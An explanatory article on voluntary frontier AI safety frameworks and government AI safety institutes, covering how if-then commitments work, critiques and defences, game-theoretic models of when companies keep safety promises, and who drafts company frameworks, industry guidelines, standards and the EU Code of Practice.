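# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and government AI safety institutes: who writes them and whether they have force

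## What the frameworks and institutes are, and what critics say of them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a system. Each company writes and names its own framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods and guidance. It usually has no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a model's release. Companies have also made voluntary pledges to governments, and industry groups and standards bodies publish their own guidelines.

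The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. People disagree about whether voluntary rules restrain anyone.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will have these safeguards in place or stop".

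The company starts with a threat, in this case that a person with little training could use a model to make a weapon. It then tests whether the model has the abilities that would make this possible. Biologists write expert-level questions for the model, and researchers may run an uplift trial to measure how much the model helps novices with the relevant work. The testers try to draw out everything the model can do, since a careless test would understate the danger.

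They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that is supposed to trigger stricter safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model reaches the threshold, it requires the stricter safeguards, such as filters against misuse and security strong enough to stop a thief from copying the model. Otherwise, work continues as before.

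Someone in the company then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. A pause commitment is a promise to halt training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Some companies attach a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if rivals proceed without similar ones. Finally, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card may also describe any pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines the model before its public release.

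Real frameworks differ from this pattern, some of them greatly. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. A company can therefore have a framework without having promised to stop at any point.

### From the first policy to the 2026 accord

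In July 2023, leading AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of the government pledges. That September, Anthropic released the first Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, and published its own outline of such policies a few days later. In November, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

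At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Several published theirs around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris that week, lists new documents from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and notes that the companies all seem to use different titles.

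Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats these changes as part of a wider political turn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then announced an order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By early November the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On the day of the order, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils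 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois have approved similar measures. As of 2026, then, safety frameworks are not all voluntary, though a large developer under the Californian law still chooses most of what goes into its own.

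Twelve companies have published a safety framework, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version up to September 2026. METR's December 2025 list also has twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had already counted twelve in March 2025, along with six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, including the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, now Z.ai. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework at Mistral or Z.ai. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that had not signed the commitments.

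### The critique

Critics of these arrangements make three claims, often together. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

**Critics say that the companies being regulated write the rules.** In its survey of AI governance, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the laboratories design the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the result alone. In September 2026, twenty organisations asked the leaders of the US Senate to have the government set safety standards and to take that power away from companies, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Few dispute that companies write their own frameworks. Outsiders sometimes help, as METR did with the first one, but METR could only advise. It is less clear how far the criticism applies to industry guidelines, official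 standards and statutes.

**Critics say the frameworks and the institutes' tests have no legal consequence.** They sometimes call them mere benchmarks, meaning standards of conduct against which outsiders measure a company, rather than the sets of test questions on which AI researchers score models. The complaint also applies to the institutes' test results, because a bad result in a voluntary test does not by itself oblige anyone to act. The Senate letter says that pledges "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The claim that the frameworks have no legal consequence was close to true when the first ones appeared, but it is now too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concedes that California holds companies legally to their own commitments. It objects that the law contains no systematic way to check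 compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

**Critics say the frameworks do not change companies' conduct when caution could lose them business.** Wildeford describes the incentive as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would gain if all were careful, but one that cuts corners while the others hold back can win the market. Critics most often cite the retreat from pause commitments as evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A panel of seven outside experts grades companies for the institute, but the institute also campaigns and signed the letter to the Senate. The changes to the pledges are public, so anyone can check them against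 earlier versions.

This last claim does not follow from the other two, though it is usually introduced with "so". A company can keep to a rule that it wrote itself and that no court would enforce, or break one that a legislature wrote. Drafting records can show who wrote a text, and statutes and case law can show what happens to those who break it, but only the record of what companies did can show whether they behaved differently.

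Some critics also worry that voluntary rules do harm. The Federation of American Scientists judged the early frameworks "net-positive" and wanted more of them, but warned that developers who look safety-conscious could make regulation seem less necessary.

### The defence

Defenders reply that a published commitment creates pressure inside the company. An employee who wants a release delayed can appeal to the company's own threshold instead of having to argue about risk from scratch. Some companies have procedures to support their commitments. Anthropic publishes a policy for reporting breaches of its framework and protecting those who report them, and OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the threats and thresholds. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, though, and the Future of Life Institute wants that power removed. Wildeford argues that companies also face pressure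 from outside, because one that publicly backslides risks outrage and then legislation. He acknowledges that this regulatory threat works only while governments and the public pay attention.

Defenders also argue that voluntary practice tests a rule before it becomes law. Good rules for a poorly understood technology are hard to write in advance, and a practice that companies have already tried gives lawmakers some evidence that it can work. Wildeford's model is aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations before a federal agency made such standards binding. American AI law has so far followed a similar path. CSIS compared six state bills with international and industry texts and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as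 an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into ones that officials can monitor and enforce. This history is probably the defenders' best evidence, though a critic can take it to show that legislatures will go no further than industry practice.

Companies can change voluntary frameworks faster than governments can pass laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A company can correct a bad threshold in weeks, but it can weaken a good one just as fast, and outsiders may not hear of it. Zhu found that developers did not identify 64% of material changes to their frameworks' commitments in their own accounts of the revisions, or 30% on a more lenient standard.

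Few of these defenders think voluntary rules are enough. Wildeford expects they will have to develop into binding regulation, and the Federation of American Scientists says they cannot replace public policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want companies to design the practices, because companies hold most of the expertise, and public bodies to verify the results. One of its authors has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Defenders and critics mainly disagree about what the documents achieve in the meantime, and whether they bring binding law closer or delay it.

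### Legal force, practical force and the test of changed behaviour

Much of the argument is confused because "force" has two meanings. A rule has legal force if a court or regulator can impose a consequence for breaking it, and practical force if it changes what a company does. A rule can have one without the other. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right about SB 53, a Californian developer could be legally required to follow its framework and still ignore it for years, because nobody is checking. A company might also hold back a profitable model solely because its own policy requires it to, even though it would face no penalty for releasing the model.

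Whether a framework has legal force can mostly be settled by reading statutes and contracts. Practical force is harder to establish, and most of the evidence companies offer for it is weak. A company gives up little by publishing a framework or running a test that everyone expects the model to pass. Convincing evidence would be a substantial sacrifice that the company would not otherwise have made, such as delaying a release, refusing a sale, or spending computing power on safeguards that no customer had asked for. A company that sacrificed little may have followed the rule only because little was at stake, and if it would have acted the same way without the rule, the rule had no effect.

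Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was the if-then commitment in operation, before California's law took effect. It is fair evidence that the frameworks have practical force, though of a limited kind, since the companies still sold the models and a prudent company might have added filters without a framework.

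Two events in 2026 show why a test of whether a safety framework has force must consider why a company acted, as well as what the act cost it. In June, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive. However much the suspension cost Anthropic, it is not evidence about the company's policy, because the government compelled it. In April, before any such order, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The framework is more likely to have caused that restriction, but one would still need some sign that the written policy made the difference and that fear of lawsuits or of the government would not have been enough. Such a sign could be a rule that plainly predated the decision and required it, testimony from people who were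 present when it was made, or a rival with a similar model and no such rule that went ahead with its release.

The retreat from pause commitments also needs careful interpretation. A company that softens a promise years before it could apply shows that it no longer wants to be bound. This hurts its credibility but doesn't show whether it would have kept the promise. Softening the promise when a model is close to the threshold and a rival is close behind is much stronger evidence that it had no practical force, because the company made the promise for that very situation.

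## Theory: when a company has reason to keep a voluntary promise

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise. In a simple economic model, though, a company has reason to keep a promise if, when it falls due, the company would lose less by keeping it than by breaking it.

### The decision for one company

If the company cares only about profit, it keeps the promise when:

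*C* + *L* < *R* + *S* + *K* + *pF*

*C* is the direct cost of the safeguard, such as staff time and idle computing power, and *L* is the profit that rivals take in the meantime. The terms on the right are the costs of breaking the promise. *R* is the damage to the company's reputation, *S* the cost of losing staff who object, and *K* the profit lost when customers leave. *F* is what a legal or regulatory response, such as a fine or a stricter law, would cost the company. Breaking the promise raises the probability of that response by *p*, so a law that will pass whatever the company does adds nothing to *p*.

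Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also treat companies as pure profit-seekers. They call this a kind of worst case, since the people who run and staff companies care about harm too. But they give several reasons to expect the right-hand side to be small in AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so few will leave over a missing safeguard. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. And a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, which caps *F* however large the harm.

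The figures in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| Promise ($ million) | *C* | *L* | *R* + *S* + *K* | *pF* | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against misuse | 20 | 10 | 75 | 5% × 500 = 25 | Keep (30 against 100) |
| Six-month pause | 200 | 1,800 | 300 | 5% × 500 = 25 | Break (2,000 against 325) |
| The same pause, with a credible threat of law | 200 | 1,800 | 300 | 50% × 4,000 = 2,000 | Keep (2,000 against 2,300) |

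The company keeps the filter promise because the filter is cheap and dropping it would look bad. The pause costs far more, nearly all of it in business lost to rivals. Because the pause promise is so prominent, breaking it does four times as much damage to the company's reputation, staffing and customer base as breaking the filter promise, but that damage is still far less than the cost of pausing. In the last row, a legislature is considering a law that would cost the company 4,000, and breaking the pause promise would make the law 50 percentage points more likely. This makes keeping the promise slightly cheaper than breaking it. If the increase were below 42.5 points, the company would break the promise.

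A law already in force would change the left-hand side as well. If every company had to pause, a company that complied would lose little business to rivals, so *L* would shrink.

The company can also rewrite the promise before it falls due, which the inequality leaves out. This weakens the promise if rewriting it has milder consequences than breaking it. Those consequences may be very small if developers leave most material changes out of their own accounts of a revision, as Zhu found.

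### Two companies

*L* depends on what rivals do. Suppose that two companies have each promised the six-month pause, with no new law in prospect. A company that races while the other pauses takes 1,800 from it. Each company that races also adds 400 to the expected losses of both, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. With the costs of pausing and of breaking the promise as before, one company's results are:

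| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | −200 | −2,400 |
| **Company races** | 1,075 | −1,125 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is 1,275 better off if it races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each loses 1,125, although each would lose only 200 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. It is also a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated but each believes it does better by defecting.

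*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company which pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), slowing down alone does reduce the risk. Three laboratories race towards AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same slow pace for all three would cut this to 6%. If one laboratory adopts that pace alone, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose several other inputs for illustration, so the exact fraction means little. The laboratory that slows down alone makes the whole sacrifice for a small part of the benefit. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each signatory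 would gain by speeding up again.

Companies that see little danger to themselves may prefer racing to a mutual pause, in which case the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, without the accident losses and the penalty for breaking the promise, racing together costs nothing while pausing together costs 200. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The companies then have no common interest in restraint, though the public might. The single-round game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure. Over the whole race, two players earn 68 points each if both always develop unsafely and 59 if both are always safe. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13%, the expected score from unsafe play falls below 59, and the players face a prisoner's dilemma.

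The game changes again if officials would punish a company that races alone but not a whole industry that races. If the punishment adds 1,500 to the lone racer's costs, racing against a rival that pauses brings a loss of 425, which is worse than the 200 lost by pausing too. If the rival races, racing is still better than pausing. Each company therefore wants to do what the other does, a situation known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. With these figures, a company should pause only if it is more than 85% sure that its rival will. Askell and colleagues argue that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats must expect retaliation later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a similar argument about states.

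Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when restraint can last. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of one, while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The firms cannot sustain a joint slow pace when the danger, expressed as a single rate, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a firm would gain by departing from it. Between these thresholds, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, if the rival never slows down, a leader that does earns about 1.5% less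 than if it had raced.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its best system for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Disclosure and outside testing let each company see what the others are doing, so they could help companies keep a promise even where nobody can punish a breach.

### Agreements under the threat of law

Economists studied the effect of *pF* on polluting firms long before frontier safety frameworks existed. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997), a working paper that preceded their article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), models a regulator that negotiates with a firm while the legislature may act if the talks fail. The firm will agree to measures that cost it less than the expected cost of the law. The regulator may accept less than the law would require,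 since the law might never pass. With one firm, some bargain always suits both sides, and it is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass. In the worked example, a firm could justify spending up to 25 to avoid a 5% chance of a law costing 500, and up to 2,000 to avoid a 50% chance of one costing 4,000.

When several firms face the threat of legislation, each can hope that the others will do enough to avert it, and this may prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms would still have reason to take part under the threat of an industry-wide tax. The AI industry looks a little like this, since twelve companies have frameworks and several large developers do not, but differences in size or national politics might explain the pattern just as well.

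The same threat can lead firms to make a promise that prevents the law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000) models consumers who must bear a cost to organise politically, and firms that can deter them by restraining themselves first. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 40. If firms voluntarily provide slightly more than 60 of the benefit, the remaining benefit is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The public is no worse off, because a successful campaign would have left it with 60 after costs.

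That result depends on the firms' restraint lasting. If a company publishes a pause commitment while a bill is pending, and the commitment helps defeat the bill, *p* might drop from 50% back to 5%. The cost of breaking the promise would then fall from 2,300 to 500, and the company would no longer have reason to keep it. This problem is more serious for AI than for a factory that has already installed a scrubber, because an AI company can rewrite its framework in weeks, while campaigners may need years to revive a bill.

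In other models, the outcome also depends on the government's choices. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, a firm's early restraint benefits society if the regulator can respond only with binding rules, but harms society if the regulator settles for a voluntary agreement. Hansen (1997) warned that some voluntary agreements reduce social welfare, and found this less likely when the legislature can veto them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. Such an agreement is a sign that *p* is already low. The White House accord of September 2026 may be an example, because it contains no penalties and the administration that signed it prefers working with companies to regulating them. However, its text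 says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Companies may want a binding rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it. A suitable safety standard that binds both companies can leave both better off, because each knows the other will do its part. But a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, because the developer cuts its effort and leaves the specialist to reach the minimum.

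### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

So far the company has known whether its promise applies. With a capability threshold, the company usually decides that for itself. If it declares that a model has crossed the threshold, it must pay *C* + *L*. If it finds that the model has not, it pays nothing unless outsiders discover the error. Let *d* be the chance that they do. The company then has reason to declare the crossing only when:

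*C* + *L* < *d*(*R* + *S* + *K* + *pF*)

Even in the last row of the example, where a strong threat of law backed the pause, *d* would have to exceed 87%. For the filter, 30% would be enough. A consequence that costs the company a lot therefore needs much better outside scrutiny than one that costs it little.

The incentive to find no danger can bias results without anyone lying, because staff choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, what score counts as dangerous and when to stop looking. They also have more reason to check a test for faults when the result is just above the threshold than when it is just below and the release can go ahead. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has since described such incentives from inside the company. A threshold worded to require safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a dangerous ability can help, because doubt then counts against release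 and cursory testing no longer saves money. Several companies added safeguards on that basis in 2025, but the incentive to find no danger would be much stronger if finding it required a pause.

### Campos and Hubinger

Two opposing essays from 2023, written soon after Anthropic published its first policy, address these questions. Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards, called such policies risk management done wrong. In his account, a company in a dangerous industry first states the probability and severity of the risk it will accept. It then searches systematically for what could go wrong and reduces the risks until they meet the limit. The new policies instead began with a model's abilities, and described some dangers as unlikely without specifying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos also objected to the competitor clause, arguing that every company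 thinks it is more responsible than its rivals.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for an AI pause should want its conditions written into RSPs. These policies set out when a company must stop and what would let it resume. He thought companies would agree to this because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. Voluntary promises would then prepare the way for law, since governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry has accepted a standard.

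Hubinger's point about future profits explains why companies sign. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of ever having to make the pause, which would cost it 2,000. The expected cost of signing is 400, or less if the company discounts the future, and the good publicity starts at once. But when the promise falls due, keeping it costs the full 2,000, so a company's readiness to sign is no evidence that it will comply. Hubinger's plan addresses this by calling for governments to make the policies mandatory, which works if the law takes effect before the expensive promises fall due.

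Campos's complaint about vague thresholds holds up well, since outsiders can rarely prove that a company has crossed one. Putting a number on the risk would not be enough, though, because a company that must keep a risk below 1% has reason to estimate it at 0.9%. Campos and Hubinger were closer on this point than their titles suggest, since Campos wanted an independently chosen panel to make the estimates and Hubinger wanted evidence, such as a commitment to an external auditor, that companies would not deliberately weaken their tests.

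The model only partly supports Campos on the competitor clause. A promise means very little if the company can invoke such a clause on its own judgement. But promises to hold back only while others do also sustain cooperation in repeated games. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep to a safe pace because each will race for ever if the other departs from it. A competitor clause could work the same way if it named the conduct that would trigger it and outsiders could check whether that conduct had occurred.

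Campos and Hubinger disagreed most about politics. Campos feared that legislators would mistake weak policies for adequate ones, while Hubinger expected early successes to lead to stronger rules. Both are possible in theory. Voluntary practice leaves the public less to gain from a law, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. It can also make the law easier to pass, as defenders of the frameworks argue, and companies that already comply may want their rivals bound. Which effect is larger depends on the case and can be determined only from the legislative record.

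### Predictions

If the model is roughly right, companies will mostly keep promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a document, running tests and adding filters. They will seldom openly break a promise that is hard to keep, because rewriting it in advance does them less harm. Pause commitments will therefore probably weaken as models approach the thresholds and competition tightens. Companies will probably be more willing to announce that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequence is easy to bear. They will probably also comply better where a law is in force or close to passing, and worse once the threat of legislation has receded.

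If a company accepted a large loss to keep its promise, even though no law was expected and its rivals were pressing ahead, that would be evidence against the model. It would suggest that reputation, staff or conscience matters more than the example assumes.

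## Drafting records: who writes the rules

The critics' first claim is that companies write the rules they are supposed to follow. Writing the rules includes several separate powers, which are drafting a text, commenting on it, approving it and amending it later. A company that does not draft a rule may still be able to change it, which matters a great deal when the documents change every few months.

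### Company frameworks

Much of the idea behind frontier safety frameworks came from outside the companies. Chris Painter of METR, the non-profit evaluator, recalls in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR formulated the original request to companies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano, the founder of METR's parent organisation, with much of the intellectual content, and Painter and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. METR's outline already included if-then commitments, a pause commitment, and a request that companies let outsiders check their compliance. METR has since written example frameworks and offers to help companies with theirs, but each company decides what to adopt.

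These outsiders had or later formed close ties to Anthropic. Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and he joined the staff in January 2025. He then led the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the pause commitment.

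The people who shaped the first policies disagreed about what the policies were for. Hubinger saw them as a way to get a pause. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards sooner, to test practices that governments could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He adds that he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known how many people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. Karnofsky was defending his own rewrite, so his account calls for some caution. But METR's 2023 outline partly supports his account, because the outline already allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if its rivals would not stop.

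Anthropic controls changes to its own safety policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same officer interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports of breaches, which staff can also make to someone else.

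The Trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Both the board and the Trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove these powers even if the Trust objected. The Trust's best protection is probably its separate right to elect directors.

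Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board can reverse a decision, which makes it the only real check within the company. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for contributing to that version. This is evidence of consultation, but outsiders cannot tell from it what anyone proposed or whether OpenAI accepted it.

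In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that it expected to revise the document before any model reached "Critical", its highest capability threshold. In August 2026 the company announced that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training and research, so it did not simply rewrite the rule to avoid slowing down. Still, the same company had set the threshold, was judging whether its own model had crossed it, and was revising the consequences.

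New laws have begun to change who handles these texts. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish its reasons for them within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company with two documents may find it easier to loosen the voluntary one, because it can do so without changing the one regulators require.

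### Industry guidelines and official standards

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own body for frontier safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund and oversee it. The Forum has also run a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, financed by members and philanthropists. Its own staff publish issue briefs and technical reports, based largely on discussions with experts at the member companies. One brief lists the components a safety framework should have. The Forum's guidelines are the clearest case, after the frameworks themselves, of companies writing guidance for companies. The guidelines may still be good, but outsiders do not see the earlier drafts, so they cannot tell whether a member weakened them.

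Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST staff drafted it. They published a concept paper and two drafts, held workshops and invited written comments from anyone. More than 240 organisations had contributed by the time NIST issued the first version in January 2023. The framework sets out a general method for organisations that build or use AI, from assigning responsibility to measuring and reducing risks. It contains no capability thresholds, and organisations choose whether to use it.

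Companies took an active part in that process, but NIST published the comments, so researchers can compare what companies requested with what changed in the text. The government controls later revisions, so politicians can still put pressure on the text. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

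Committees write international standards. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. National standards bodies choose the experts and cast the votes. A draft generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can't vote, but they can pay employees to spend years on committee work, which few charities or universities can afford.

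The best-known figures on corporate membership concern the European committee, JTC 21. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These figures do not show who wrote which clause, and corporate members may disagree with one another, since many companies buy AI systems rather than sell them. The figures are also weak evidence about frontier safety, because the committee mainly writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

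### The European Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a frontier safety framework written by outsiders. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to adopt a framework. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and some 1,000 participants gave feedback, according to Euronews (2025).

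The experts chaired four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three produced the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance. The experts published three drafts for comment before delivering the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, and no signatory can amend it alone.

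Companies nonetheless had better access to the chairs than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Companies that develop general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes. In the large meetings, these organisations could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted written questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, would normally consider the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that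 only minor changes were still possible.

The investigators also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process and, according to their sources, summarised written comments for it. One firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Another, the think tank CEPS, had several of the largest technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners disagreed and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the closing stage as well.

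Google, by contrast, told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. An industry lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the rules as overly prescriptive. The developers were a small minority of the participants, but they had meetings with the drafters that most participants could not attend.

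### From access to influence

Access gives a company a chance to change a text. Showing that it did requires comparing the drafts with the company's requests and ruling out other reasons for the change.

Corporate Europe Observatory found one change that closely matched an industry request. The second draft required every signatory with a highly capable model to assess systemic risks including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft, in papers with identical wording, asked for this risk to be moved to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. The copyright terms also became weaker. For example, a duty to carry out due diligence on other parties' datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

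The match on discrimination is good evidence that the companies got what they wanted, but weaker evidence of why they got it. The papers the investigators saw had gone to national governments, so they do not show that the workshops led to the change. The change also had a legal argument in its favor, since the AI Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and far simpler software can discriminate. The chairs may have found that argument convincing regardless of who made it. A record of their reasons for each change would help to settle the question.

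Political scientists have faced this problem in other industries. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss, Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Removing the discrimination clause clearly favoured the industry, and companies clearly lobbied for it. People can still dispute whether the public interest required the clause in this Code and what caused its removal.

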